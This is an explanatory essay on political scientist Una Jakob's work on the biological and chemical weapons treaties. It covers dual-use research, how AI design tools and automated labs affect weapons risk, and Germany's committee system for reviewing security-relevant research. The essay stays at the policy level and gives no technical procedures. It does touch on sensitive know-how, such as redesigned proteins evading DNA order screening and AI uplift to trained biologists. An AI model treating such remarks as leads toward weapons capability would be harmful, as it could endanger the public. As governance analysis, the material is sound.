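# Una Jakob on emerging technologies and the control of biological and chemical weapons

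## Una Jakob's work and the two treaties

Una Jakob is a political scientist at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) who studies the international bans on biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans weapons that spread disease-causing organisms or toxins (poisons that living things produce). The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993, bans weapons that do harm through the toxic properties of a chemical. Jakob has worked on these bans for about two decades. Part of her work, much of it written with colleagues, concerns what new biology, laboratory automation and artificial intelligence (AI) mean for them.

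Jakob begins with the prohibitions on biological and chemical weapons and the norms behind them, meaning shared standards of what states may and may not do. Technologists who write about AI and biological weapons tend to begin with capability: what a model can do, how much training it replaces, and who could get hold of it. The research programme of Jakob's group, PRIF's *Research Group Biological and Chemical Weapons Control*, also starts with the bans, then covers the political and technological problems they face and the options for strengthening them. In describing the programme, PRIF rates the norms as "currently solid and near-universal". On this view, new techniques are one of several sources of strain, along with great-power rivalry and weak institutions, and each matters for its effect on a rule that most states still keep.

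Jakob studied political science and English in Frankfurt and joined PRIF in 2002, according to her PRIF staff profile, *Dr Una Jakob*. She completed her doctorate in 2018 and a year later published a book on the disarmament policies of Ireland and Canada. The book is a constructivist analysis, which means it explains what states do by their identities and shared norms as well as by their interests. According to the author's note to Jakob's *Risks from the laboratory?* (2021), she has regularly taken part in the BWC's conferences in Geneva since 2004 and has sat on the German joint committee for security-relevant research since April 2021.

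Her older publications appear under the names Una Becker (until 2008) and Una Becker-Jakob (from then until 2019). In 2005 she, Harald Müller and Carmen Wunderlich proposed an interim way of dealing with suspected breaches of the BWC. She also wrote a 2013 chapter on arms control norms and technology with Elvira Rosert, Giorgio Franceschini and Annette Schaper, so her interest in the subject long predates the current excitement about AI.

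Since 2022 she has led the project on compliance and enforcement in CBWNet, a joint research network on the norms against chemical and biological weapons. Since 2023 she has also co-headed the biological and chemical weapons group in CNTR, the Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research, which PRIF runs with the universities of Darmstadt and Giessen. An undated profile, *Biography Dr. Una JAKOB*, describes her as leader of PRIF's own group on the subject, Biological and Chemical Disarmament and Security, as co-leader of the CNTR group, and as involved in CBWNet. In the 2024 issue of CNTR's yearly *Monitor*, *Perspectives on Dual Use*, Jakob wrote the annex on the treaties and co-wrote the opening chapter with four others. The contents list credits the chapters on biotechnology and on AI in biology to the CNTR researcher Kadri Reis.

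### What the treaties ban and permit

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war between its parties. Many governments joined with a declaration that in effect kept their right to retaliate in kind. In CNTR's *International Treaties Related to Biological Weapons Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2024), the annex she signed alone, Jakob explains that the ban on use has since become customary international law. The ban therefore binds all states, including those that haven't joined the Protocol, and also applies in civil wars.

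The Protocol left states free to build and keep the weapons, and the BWC closed that gap for biological weapons. Jakob calls it the oldest treaty to prohibit an entire category of weapons. Its members may not develop, produce, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. They must also stop the relevant materials from spreading to would-be weapon makers, cooperate on peaceful uses of biology and put the treaty into national law. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190 states parties, after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025.

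The BWC's list of forbidden acts omits use and research. Omitting use matters little in practice because, as Alexanian, Berman and colleagues point out in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026), nobody can use a biological weapon without first developing, producing or otherwise acquiring it. Omitting research has larger consequences. Jakob supposes that the negotiators left it out because so much of biology can serve both good and bad ends, and is so closely tied to public health, that a ban on particular kinds of research would also have prohibited useful work. Vaccines, diagnostics and defence against biological attack all remain lawful.

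The text of the CWC goes further. It bans use as well as development, production, stockpiling and transfer, and obliges states to destroy the chemical weapons and production plants they have. Article I, in the treaty text hosted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also forbids riot control agents such as tear gas "as a method of warfare", although police may use them domestically. The treaty permits toxic chemicals for industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack, so a chemical plant may make and handle highly poisonous substances every day without breaching it.

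The larger difference is institutional. The CWC has the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with a permanent staff and its own inspectors. Each new member has 30 days to send the OPCW its first declarations, according to *Information About the Convention* by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), and inspectors can then compare these with what they find on site. The BWC has a small Implementation Support Unit and no verification system, meaning no agreed procedures for checking whether states comply. Since 1986, members have promised to file annual reports on certain activities, which the UN disarmament office, UNODA, describes as a means to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or, as NTI notes, complain to the UN Security Council. Negotiations on stronger measures collapsed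 in 2001.

The BWC therefore has the more sweeping ambition in biology but the weaker institutions. In discussing the treaty's fiftieth anniversary in 2025, SIPRI draws much the same contrast between a strong norm and the great difficulty of turning it into working institutions. This contrast also explains why Jakob, who regards the prohibition itself as comprehensive, spends so much of her effort on compliance. For an analysis of the treaty, she refers readers to her chapter on the BWC in a 2022 research handbook on arms control law, edited by Thilo Marauhn and Eric Myjer.

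### The general purpose criterion

Both treaties rest on what lawyers call the general purpose criterion, under which an agent or chemical is banned according to the purpose it is meant for. A list of forbidden substances would be easy to apply, but it would go out of date as soon as somebody made something new, and it would work badly for materials that also have ordinary uses.

Article I of the BWC bans microbial and other biological agents, and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", when they are "of types and in quantities that have no justification for prophylactic ...". It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins "for hostile purposes or ...". It names no organisms. A laboratory may keep a trace of a toxin to calibrate a diagnostic test, but would struggle to justify a warehouse full of it.

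The CWC achieves a similar result in a slightly different way. Article II, which the OPCW reproduces on its website, counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients from which they are made) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Chlorine, for example, is legal when used to treat water but counts as a chemical weapon when put in a bomb. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* warns that defining chemical weapons as most people picture them, as shells with poison inside, would cover only a small part of what the treaty forbids.

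Each formula thus refers both to purpose and to type and quantity, which an inspector could in principle examine. Christopher Daase, Jakob, Niklas Schörnig, Malte Göttsche and Thilo Marauhn argue in the opening chapter of the *Monitor*'s German edition, CNTR's *Perspektiven auf Dual Use* (2024), that the BWC and CWC could become comprehensive only because the drafters wrote purpose into the definition of the weapon. This creates uncertainty, since people can disagree about a purpose far more easily than about an object. The reference to types and quantities is there partly to narrow that disagreement.

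Both treaties are weak on who settles such disagreements. Even the OPCW, which the five authors count among the most impressive bodies ever set up to carry out a treaty, has only a limited role in applying the criterion, and the BWC has no such organisation. Interpretation is left largely to the member states. According to the CNTR chapter, this creates a mismatch between internationally agreed standards and decisions that each government makes for itself. The authors think the most promising remedy is to add objective criteria that would leave less room for interpretation without narrowing the ban. They concede that this would be hard, and they do not draft any. The proposal is sensible as far as it goes, but an objective criterion can easily turn into a list and have the same weaknesses as other lists.

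The Salisbury poisoning shows what those weaknesses would have meant. On 4 March 2018, the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia were poisoned in the English city with a Novichok nerve agent, according to the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, SWP (2018). Britain blamed Russia, which rejected the accusation. The CWC does list chemicals in three "schedules" in an annex, but in March 2018 none of them included a Novichok. The OPCW's scientific advisers had reported in 2011 and 2013 that they had too little information about these agents.

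The Novichok used in Salisbury was already a prohibited weapon, even though the CWC's schedules did not yet list it. The CWC treats as toxic any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, and attempted murder is not a permitted purpose. The schedules list chemicals identified "for the application of verification measures", in the treaty's words, which Alexanian and colleagues quote. They do not define what counts as a chemical weapon, so an unlisted agent was no more lawful than a listed one. It was, however, easier to keep out of the OPCW's routine checks, which was a real weakness. In November 2019 the member states added Novichok agents to the schedules, the first time they had extended the lists.

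The arms control researcher Meier (2018), in *Salisbury*, counted the attack as one more apparent violation of the existing ban, not as a loophole in it, and urged governments to use the CWC's own fact-finding procedures. That June, Jakob, still writing under her earlier name, treated Salisbury and the chemical attacks in Syria as tests of the prohibition in *Chemiewaffenkontrolle unter Stress* (Becker-Jakob 2018). In her assessment, the OPCW had the expertise and instruments to clear up such incidents, but states did not always make the best use of them, and enforcement depended on political support. The weakness she identified was a lack of political will to act on the rule, which rewording Article II would not fix.

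The same reasoning applies to agents that do not exist yet. Jakob writes in her CNTR annex that because the BWC's ban attaches to intent, it automatically covers all relevant new developments in science and technology. UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* describes the ban as covering agents "naturally or artificially created or altered", and their components. Alexanian and colleagues examine whether the ban covers gene synthesis, the making of DNA or RNA from a digital sequence, which barely existed as a technique when diplomats wrote the treaty. They rely on the treaty's words about origin and method of production, its declared aim of excluding biological weapons "completely", a review conference's statement that Article I applies to all relevant developments in the life sciences, and the general principle that international law is neutral between technologies.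 The treaty's words about origin and method of production largely settle the question, and the other arguments would matter mainly against a government determined to read them narrowly.

A pathogen or toxin designed with the help of AI is therefore a biological weapon if someone makes it for a hostile purpose, even if the agent is new. If it is a toxin, the CWC also applies. However, the BWC bans agents, weapons and equipment, not research. Its application to a design that exists only as a computer file is therefore less clear than its application to a physical culture, at least until someone can show that the design was a step towards a weapon. The criterion also does not help anyone detect a novel agent or prove its maker's intent.

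### Biosafety, biosecurity and dual use

Not everyone uses the terms biosafety and biosecurity in the same way. Jakob's 2021 article defines both narrowly. Biosafety means measures against the accidental release of pathogens from laboratories, for example through a faulty air filter. Biosecurity means preventing unauthorised access to pathogens, such as the theft of a culture. The suspicion that the virus behind COVID-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory by accident concerns biosafety. Jakob judged this suspicion impossible to confirm or rule out on the information then available.

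Many governments and researchers use "biosecurity" broadly, for protection against every kind of biological danger, from natural epidemics to state weapons programmes. The BWC's text mentions neither "biosafety" nor "biosecurity", but both terms have become common at its meetings over the past twenty years. Its members do not fully agree on what they mean. Jakob found that over the same period governments largely stopped discussing binding, state-centred measures for transparency and verification, and concentrated on preparing their own countries for outbreaks of whatever origin. Given this shift, the narrow definitions are useful because they keep laboratory precautions distinct from disarmament, since a country can have excellent laboratory security and still run a weapons programme.

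In arms control, dual use usually describes goods with both civilian and military applications, such as computer chips or aircraft engines. In biology, the relevant distinction is between legitimate and hostile purposes, because the BWC leaves no lawful offensive use of pathogens but permits defensive military work. Dual use there means that knowledge, materials or technology produced for good reasons could also serve a weapons programme, a terrorist or a criminal. Much of biology fits that description, which makes it too broad a basis for rules. Scientists and regulators therefore single out dual use research of concern (DURC), legitimate research whose results others could misuse directly and with severe consequences.

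## How advances in biology and AI could weaken the bans

Research of concern is only one form of dual use in biology. Ordinary work on vaccines or immunity can also strain the BWC, because other governments may be unable to tell what it is for. Daase, Jakob, Schörnig, Göttsche and Marauhn discuss both problems in the CNTR chapter on dual use, and add that possible misuse is easier to spot in a prototype than in basic research, where even the scientists may not foresee it.

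### Purposes that outsiders cannot see

The five authors take vaccines as an example. A government may develop a vaccine against a potential weapon agent to protect its soldiers and population from attack, or to shield troops who are preparing to use that agent themselves. Research on immune responses is similarly ambiguous, since a scientist who understands how the body fights an agent can try to strengthen that response or evade it. Much of the laboratory work may look the same in either case.

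The overlap with public health adds to the difficulty. Measures that contain an ordinary epidemic also blunt a biological attack, and a well-protected population is a less attractive target. Governments therefore have good reasons to study dangerous pathogens, and an outside observer learns little from the fact that they do. The authors conclude that context and intention may largely determine whether a state's activities count as offensive or defensive. This complicates compliance checks, investigations of suspected breaches and controls on technology transfers.

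This makes it harder for states to trust that others are keeping to the prohibition, though it doesn't narrow what is prohibited. A government that can't tell whether a rival's vaccine programme is defensive may expand its own, leaving the rival with the same uncertainty. The CNTR publication does not describe such a spiral, but it is a plausible consequence of the example given there and could start without anyone breaking the treaty.

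Jakob and ten colleagues describe a newer complication in *Risiken und Chancen neuer Technologien* (2026), a chapter in the Friedensgutachten, the yearly peace report of German research institutes. Whether a biological design is harmful often depends on its surroundings, so it is hard to judge from a genetic sequence or a computer model. A protein that seems harmless by itself may be harmful inside a living system. This makes the BWC's test of "types and quantities" harder to apply, because a digital sequence has no quantity and its type may be unclear until somebody builds it.

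### Well-meant research with dangerous results

Legitimate research can also create unintended hazards. The CNTR publication traces the public debate about this to an Australian experiment published in 2001. The researchers wanted to make mice infertile because the country had too many of them, but they accidentally removed the animals' immunity to mousepox instead. The result caused alarm because others might use it to weaken human immunity to smallpox, a related disease. The researchers had no interest in weapons, so a review of their intentions alone would have found nothing wrong.

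In 2002 another team reported that it had made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. This undermined the assumption, behind much laboratory security, that anyone who wanted a virus would first need a sample. Three years later, researchers reconstructed the vanished influenza virus that had caused the pandemic of 1918–1920. Jakob counts this reconstruction and the later synthesis of a virus related to smallpox among the experiments that critics have called too dangerous. She explains that scientists often do such work to understand dangerous pathogens and to assess and reduce pandemic risk.

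The best-known dispute concerned H5N1 bird flu. In 2011 and 2012, teams in the United States and the Netherlands produced variants of the virus that spread more readily among ferrets, whose immune system is a good model for the human one. They wanted to assess whether H5N1 could cause a human pandemic, which the CNTR authors believe could be even worse than COVID-19. Critics objected that such research could help create the danger it was meant to avert. The dispute spread worldwide and prompted Germany's debate on how to handle this research. Biologists call much of this work "gain-of-function" research because it gives a pathogen new or stronger properties.

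Jakob does not treat these experiments as an imminent danger. Laboratories usually carry them out under strict precautions, which she thinks make theft difficult and accidental release unlikely. But she points out that accidents with pathogens have happened repeatedly. In 2021, she expected that the experience of COVID-19 might lead to more such experiments.

None of the cases shows a government breaking the BWC, and their effect on the ban is indirect. They add to the lawful knowledge that an unlawful programme could use, and results cannot be withdrawn once published, even if the laboratory keeps the virus itself secure. They also give suspicious governments more grounds for suspicion, since a state could hide offensive work by describing it as pandemic research.

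### States and terrorists

In 2021 Jakob found that breaches of the almost universally accepted ban on biological weapons had been rare. But she thought that political change, as well as new technology, could make the weapons an option for countries that "would not shy away from norm violations".

She was less worried about terrorists. There had been only isolated attacks and attempts, such as the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States and a foiled 2018 plot in Cologne to spread the plant toxin ricin. She called the technological hurdles to synthesising or modifying pathogens for terrorist use "very high". She added that pathogens from disputed experiments might appeal to terrorists or criminals but would be hard to steal.

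Her phrase covers making or altering a pathogen, not every possible attack. *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a study by the German parliament's technology assessment office, reports that the Rajneesh sect contaminated restaurant food with salmonella in 1984. Neither that attack nor the anthrax letters required an elaborate means of delivery. The office thinks simple methods could remain the most likely choice for non-state groups. Such attacks have so far caused few deaths, but the office does not assume this will continue.

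### AI models and automated laboratories

Jakob made her 2021 assessment before chatbots came into general use. Her clearest statements on AI since then were written with co-authors. In the Friedensgutachten chapter, they write that AI design tools can now rapidly predict protein structures, improve genetic sequences and design biological functions. These tools speed up the development of medicines and vaccines, but they also lower the technical hurdles to designing or altering biological agents, which adds to concerns that long predate AI. Jakob and her co-authors see a similar effect in chemistry from the growing use of AI in drug development and the automation of laboratory work.

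The authors thus present AI mainly as intensifying an old problem, but they see one difficulty that is more specific to it. Export controls have only limited effect on AI because it consists largely of software, which people can copy easily and often obtain freely. Governments would have to control abstract functions instead of identifiable products, which the authors consider hardly practicable. It also becomes harder for states to carry out their BWC duty to prevent the spread of weapon-making materials when the means of making weapons include downloadable AI models.

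The 2025 issue of CNTR's yearly *Monitor* was devoted to AI. In its announcement, PRIF (2025) wrote that AI already helps chemists and biologists discover and synthesise molecules and can even carry out experiments autonomously. It warned that dual-use research in this area could open simpler routes to chemical and biological weapons. Jakob is one of sixteen authors listed in the announcement, with no chapters attributed to individuals, so the warning cannot be attributed to her in particular. Göttsche, one of the editors, said that the issue deals with technologies already in use or close to it because gloomy visions of fully automated war dominate much of the debate. According to the Darmstadt research group PEASEC, the issue also covers DNA synthesis and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules found in nature.

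Faster chemical discovery could lead to more chemicals like Novichok, which the CWC banned but did not list in its schedules. AI tools can propose many new molecules, but changing the schedules is still a slow diplomatic process.

Kadri Reis gives a more detailed account of the biological side in *Technological Implications of AI in Biorisk* (2024), her single-author chapter in the CNTR Monitor. She distinguishes between large language models (the systems behind chatbots), biological design tools and AI that automates laboratory work. Language models gather scattered information and explain it in plain terms. They can also help plan experiments, work out why they failed and program laboratory robots. Design tools predict or propose proteins and genetic sequences. Reis includes a chart, adapted from the researcher Jonas Sandbrink, in which language models increase the number of people able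 to cause harm and future design tools increase the worst harm a biological agent could do.

In 2024, Reis described design tools as limited to proteins with fairly simple, single functions. But by May 2026, according to the Bundestag study, researchers had used them in a number of cases to design or redesign complex proteins with various functions. In principle, someone could use such a tool to design a more dangerous toxin, but would still need slow and costly laboratory work to find out whether it worked. Reis also reported a fear that DNA suppliers' checks on orders could miss redesigned proteins, and researchers have since shown that this can happen. However, experiments suggest that proteins redesigned with open-source models tend to lose their function, especially large ones.

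Whole pathogens are much harder to design than single proteins. How a virus spreads or escapes the immune system depends on many interactions with its host, and the Bundestag study found too little good data for AI models to improve such properties reliably. It concluded that the models available in May 2026 could not design entirely new pathogens. That limit is partly due to missing data, so it could shift as researchers collect more.

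Automation could reduce the need for practical skill. Reis cites ChemCrow, an AI agent for chemistry that can do tasks such as planning a synthesis, and notes that experts still disagree about whether biological experiments can become fully automated. "Cloud labs", commercial automated laboratories that customers use over the internet, already spare researchers some manual work, but customers still need to know a good deal about the materials and methods involved.

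Researchers have also combined AI with robots in "self-driving" laboratories, which design, make and test enzymes in repeated cycles. At least one published system takes instructions in ordinary language. The Bundestag study warns that if such a system existed for dangerous agents and anyone could use it, the hurdles would fall considerably, even for people without biological training. Building one takes so much money and expertise that the study regards it as mainly an option for states or groups with state support. For now, the most powerful form of automation is therefore more relevant to Jakob's concern about governments than to her judgement about terrorists.

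### How much AI helps in practice

How far AI has changed what terrorists can do depends on how much it helps people with different levels of skill. Several language models match human experts on biology benchmarks, and some clearly beat them. The Bundestag study also describes a recent experiment in which students with little or no experience of biology gave much better answers when they used several models together, sometimes matching or surpassing experts. But several larger studies had found no statistically significant benefit for either beginners or experts.

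In the first large laboratory trial of whether language models help novices, people with little laboratory experience attempted some basic tasks in molecular biology. The models helped them no more than ordinary internet tools did. This is the most relevant evidence on novices, because a person who can answer questions about a procedure may still be unable to carry it out. But it is a single trial of basic tasks, and it did not test what happens when people combine chatbots with specialised biological models.

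People with scientific training may benefit more from AI. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with the biosecurity specialist Richard Moulange, reports research by the AI company Anthropic in which AI assistance made PhD-level biologists meaningfully better at tasks relevant to weapons. The effect grew with each new generation of models. The Bundestag study left open how much trained people benefit and called for more laboratory trials, possibly at regular intervals.

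Reassuring results should also be read with caution. Reis reported in the CNTR Monitor that critics faulted the design and statistics of early studies that found no significant increase in risk. Published findings could also be skewed, because researchers who found a model dangerously helpful might not publish that result. For security reasons, researchers in many studies do not disclose their test tasks, which makes it hard to judge how closely the tests resemble the work of making a weapon.

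Jakob's "very high" still seems a fair description of the hurdles facing a novice who wants to make or modify a pathogen. According to the Bundestag study, the chance that a novice would complete a whole project is relatively small, even with advanced language models, but nobody can reliably predict how long this will last. The phrase is harder to defend for trained biologists, a much smaller group but the one from which a weapons programme or a capable terrorist organisation would try to recruit. The 2026 chapter that Jakob co-signed describes falling hurdles, which is compatible with her earlier view because a very high hurdle can come down a long way and still stop most people.

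### Capability and motive

Specialists disagree about how much these technical changes matter. In *Revolution or Evolution*, which looks five to ten years ahead, Zarka (2026) writes that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have traditionally depended on physical materials, specialised facilities and human expertise, and that AI is changing this in ways that demand attention. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that technical and policy experts at a roundtable broadly agreed that advances in biology and AI are changing biological risks.

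Technical change could also make biological weapons seem more militarily useful to governments. In a statement on AI and biology, NTI (2025) warned that AI might weaken defences, for instance by helping attackers evade disease surveillance or make medical treatments less effective. A government that had dismissed biological weapons as unreliable, or as pointless against a well-prepared enemy, might then reconsider.

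The opposing argument starts from political motives. States were able to build biological weapons long before AI, and most have chosen not to. The Bundestag study gives this argument considerable support, finding that the new tools do not seem essential to a state programme, although they could speed up particular steps. Mass production and sophisticated delivery depend on them very little. The study finds it conceivable that a state would choose limited battlefield use, or covert operations to destabilise another country. It suggests that a nuclear-armed government that can withstand sanctions might face no intolerable consequences, even if others proved that it was responsible. Such a government could be tempted to use biological weapons even without scientific advances.

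Recent allegations about chemical weapons also suggest that new technology has played little part in any erosion of the ban. According to the Friedensgutachten, the OPCW has detected the tear gas CS in three investigations in combat areas of the war in Ukraine since 2024, but had no authority to establish who had used it. Germany and several other states accuse Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin, but the accusation still lacks independent confirmation. Police forces use CS against rioters, and armies used chloropicrin in the First World War.

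Chemical weapons are an imperfect guide to biological ones, however, because the older chemicals are comparatively easy to obtain and use. The two sides are also partly discussing different actors. The argument from motive is strongest for states, which already have laboratories and scientists, while falling technical barriers matter most for small groups with the motive but not the means. Jakob's 2021 assessment is consistent with both arguments, since she named political change and technology together as reasons some states might reconsider.

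Jakob and her co-authors in the Friedensgutachten consider it difficult or even impossible to regulate technical innovation beyond the general purpose criterion, because so much of biology is dual use.

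## Rules for research that could be misused

Scientists and governments can set rules for individual experiments even if innovation as a whole is too broad to regulate. In her 2021 article, Jakob called for criteria for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research of concern (DURC). She wanted several disciplines to define these criteria together, and natural scientists, social scientists and lawyers to take part in the wider work on biosafety and biosecurity. A virologist can judge what an experiment might reveal about a pathogen, but a political scientist may know more about which governments would want to misuse the result. The criteria should minimise the risks of biological research without unduly restricting scientific freedom.

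She also wanted researchers to study whether globally harmonised standards and regulations could improve biosafety and biosecurity in the long run, and how countries could agree on them. Differences between national rules matter because a team that faces strict rules at home may be able to do the same work abroad, and an escaped pathogen could spread across borders.

These proposals for further study leave the hardest choices open. Jakob did not draft the criteria, say who should stop an experiment that failed them, or choose between binding law and self-regulation by scientists. People also disagree about which restrictions are undue, though almost everyone agrees that undue ones should be avoided.

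### How Germany reviews a project

Germany already had a system for this kind of weighing. After the dispute over H5N1 flu, the German Research Foundation (DFG), a major research funder, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, set up the Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research. Jakob joined it in April 2021, and the Leopoldina's *Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research*, a web page last edited on 4 December 2025, still lists her as a member.

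In 2024 Jakob published *Applying Ethics in the Handling of Dual Use Research* with Kraemer, Kraus and Lengauer in the journal *Research Ethics*. The article tests the committee's review questions on a case involving AI. Kraus and Lengauer also sit on the committee, which Lengauer co-chairs, so at least three of the four authors have a stake in the system.

Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), who are on the committee's staff, describe the procedure in detail in its fifth progress report, *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*. The report sets out the committee's rules, surveys and views on new risks. These views are the committee's, and Jakob is one of its eleven members.

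The system is based on *Scientific Freedom and Scientific Responsibility*, recommendations that the DFG and the Leopoldina first issued in 2014 and the Joint Committee updated in 2022. They apply to every discipline. Research counts as "security-relevant" if others could misuse its results to harm people, their freedom or property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. The narrower label "of concern" means much the same as it does in "dual use research of concern" (DURC).

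Researchers make the first check themselves. If they see a significant risk, they should consult a Committee for Ethics in Security-Relevant Research (KEF, from its German initials). By September 2024, Germany had at least 122 KEFs or comparable bodies, which advised more than 300 research institutions. About two-thirds of these institutions could turn to a permanent committee, while most of the others relied on a single commissioner. The Joint Committee gives the KEFs model statutes and a forum for sharing experience, but leaves individual cases to the institutions. If a case is too difficult for a KEF, the Leopoldina can appoint a working group to assess it.

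Under the model statutes, researchers should seek advice before a project starts. The DFG also asks grant applicants to look for direct risks of seriously harmful misuse and, if they find any, to explain how the benefits compare and how they would reduce the risks. If their university's rules require a KEF's involvement, they should attach the KEF's statement. In some funding calls, for example on quantum technology, the federal research ministry itself requires applicants to involve their institution's KEF if there is one.

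The Joint Committee drew up guiding questions for these reviews in 2020. Researchers ask themselves whether their project is likely to be security-relevant, whether their partners could add to the risks, and whether the work conflicts with the law. The KEF then examines the aims of the researchers and their sponsors, and asks whether it has enough expertise to judge the project. It asks whether the same risks could already arise from published work, how likely direct misuse is, how much damage it could do and what countermeasures exist. It also considers the harm that could follow if nobody did the research. Before giving its advice, it considers whether conditions or changes to the publication would reduce the risks enough, and whether it should review the project again.

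These questions cover much of what Jakob wanted to include in her criteria, but they set no thresholds. The committee chose not to prescribe general ethical criteria or "red lines" because it thinks each case needs its own assessment. Two KEFs could therefore reach different conclusions about the same experiment, whereas Jakob wanted researchers to explore harmonisation.

### What happens when a committee objects

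A KEF can advise against a project but cannot forbid it. In the preface to the fifth report, Gerald Haug and Katja Becker, the presidents of the Leopoldina and the DFG, write that individual researchers remain responsible for deciding whether to go ahead. A negative opinion may still make funding harder to get if applicants have to submit the opinion. The laws on genetic engineering, infection protection and work with biological substances apply regardless of the KEF's advice.

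In the committee's survey for 2022 and 2023, 11 KEFs had advised on at least 30 potentially security-relevant projects. They approved at least seven without conditions and 11 with conditions, and advised against two entirely. The surveyed KEFs took between a week and three months to handle an enquiry.

Some conditions dealt with the kinds of experiment that had prompted the German debate. Researchers working with potentially pandemic pathogens had to bring risky results back to the KEF before publishing them. In other cases, KEFs recommended a higher biological safety level than the state authority had specified, or advised against creating pathogen variants that nobody had described before. These examples suggest that a KEF can make a project safer without stopping it.

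In the two outright rejections, one KEF concluded that an energy research project was clearly an arms cooperation, and another objected to Chinese partners known to work with China's military. These cases reflect the greater attention the committee paid to research security after taking advice from outside experts in 2023. PRIF's *Security, Science, Responsibility* describes research security as protecting scientific work from espionage, unwanted leaks and uses that contradict shared values. It overlaps with the problem of dangerous experiments, but a project with trustworthy partners can still produce results that others could misuse. Haug and Becker warn against overburdening the KEFs with new tasks.

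Across four surveys covering 2016 to 2023, KEFs discussed at least 124 cases and gave outright negative advice in nine, or about 7 per cent. The committee regards research of concern as a rare exception in academic science. The figures are consistent with this view but cannot confirm it, because a KEF can only assess projects it hears about. Only 72 of 142 contact persons took part in the latest survey, so the true number of cases is probably higher. On average, respondents rated their KEF's visibility at less than 50 per cent, so some researchers with risky projects may not know where to seek advice.

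### Self-regulation or binding law

In 2014 the Deutscher Ethikrat, Germany's national ethics council, recommended several stricter measures, including a national law on DURC. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, describes this approach as partly competing with that of the DFG and the Leopoldina, which rely on scientists to regulate themselves.

The council based its position mainly on the precautionary principle. *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology* explains that this principle puts the burden of proof on scientists, who must show that the research should go ahead and that they are doing it responsibly. Researchers in the German system are also asked to justify risky work, but if they fail to convince a KEF, they can still go ahead if the law allows it.

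Salloch argues that professional self-governance is not enough to preserve biosecurity. Part of the problem is that research ethics committees traditionally protect study participants, and Salloch points out that they need specific knowledge and guidance to judge biosecurity risks. The fifth report supports this concern. At more than a third of the German institutions with access to a review body, an ethics committee handles security-relevant research as an extra task. Where these committees come from medical and psychological ethics, their application forms still focus mainly on test subjects' welfare.

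The DFG and the Leopoldina reply that further laws could control the opportunities and risks of research only to a limited extent. Methods change constantly, and scientists can rarely predict their results or how others will use them. Haug and Becker add that removing every risk would paralyse research with documentation and reviews. The committee points out that failing to do research can be unethical, for example if it prevents the development of a vaccine. The German constitution protects freedom of research, although Haug and Becker accept that this freedom must be balanced against other constitutional goods.

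Their reply works well against a statutory list of forbidden experiments, which would go out of date as quickly as a list of forbidden agents. It works less well against a law that requires researchers to consult a KEF before starting certain kinds of work, because such a law could be written without trying to predict the results. The higher education laws of Brandenburg, Hesse, Lower Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein already require research ethics committees to be involved. A national duty to consult would help with the visibility problem, but it would satisfy the precautionary principle only if somebody also had the power to forbid the work.

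Jakob's 2021 article mentions both standards and regulations, so it is compatible with either approach. The DFG and the Leopoldina argue against further legislation, but Jakob's membership of their committee does not show that she agrees with them.

Self-regulation could also become more systematic without a new law. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) recommends standard screening questions in ordinary ethics and biosafety forms, mandatory training, and a national advisory panel for difficult cases. Quicker reviews of low-risk projects would leave more time for dangerous ones. At least 30 German institutions already use checklists or guiding questions, so making them routine would be a modest change. It would also alert reviewers to projects whose risks the scientists had not recognised.

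The World Health Organization (WHO) published its *Global Guidance Framework for the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* in 2022, a year after Jakob's article. In *Oversight of Dual-Use Research* (2024), Guraiib, Ross and colleagues explain that the framework covers how countries govern biological risks, including dual-use research, and encourages them to involve governments and scientific bodies. It is narrower than the German recommendations because it covers only the life sciences, but it gives governments a larger role. The framework gives countries a common reference point, but it is voluntary and cannot make them apply the same standards, so it only partly answers Jakob's question about global harmonisation.

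### AI models made by companies

The 2024 article applies the German review questions to AI, which Jakob's 2021 article does not discuss. In a simulated KEF consultation, she and her co-authors examined a study of software that drug developers use to predict whether a molecule is toxic. The study showed that such software could identify thousands of largely unknown, highly toxic substances within hours. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert caution that someone would still have to make most of these substances and test their stability and effects before knowing whether they could serve as weapons.

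The guiding questions are hard to apply to this case. The software has a peaceful medical purpose, so asking about the researchers' aims would raise little concern. The likelihood of direct misuse is harder to judge, because a list of molecules is not a weapon but could show someone where to start making one. A KEF could advise the researchers to leave details out of their publication, but this would not stop others with similar software from repeating the work.

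KEFs have even more difficulty influencing AI models that companies develop. The German recommendations address researchers and research institutions, and each KEF advises the institutions it serves. One industry association has named a contact person for security-relevant research, but that gives no KEF authority over the association's members. A company that pays for its own research also does not need to submit a KEF's opinion to the DFG. German rules on experiments with pathogens apply to private laboratories, but a company can train an AI model without handling a pathogen.

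KEFs can do more about models developed at universities. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems but exempts those built and used solely for scientific research. A university team's biological design tool could therefore fall outside the Act but still come before a KEF. The guiding questions list usage agreements as one way to reduce risks, so a KEF could recommend one before the team releases its model. A KEF could also raise concerns about a company's model if the company were working with a university, since the questions cover research partners.

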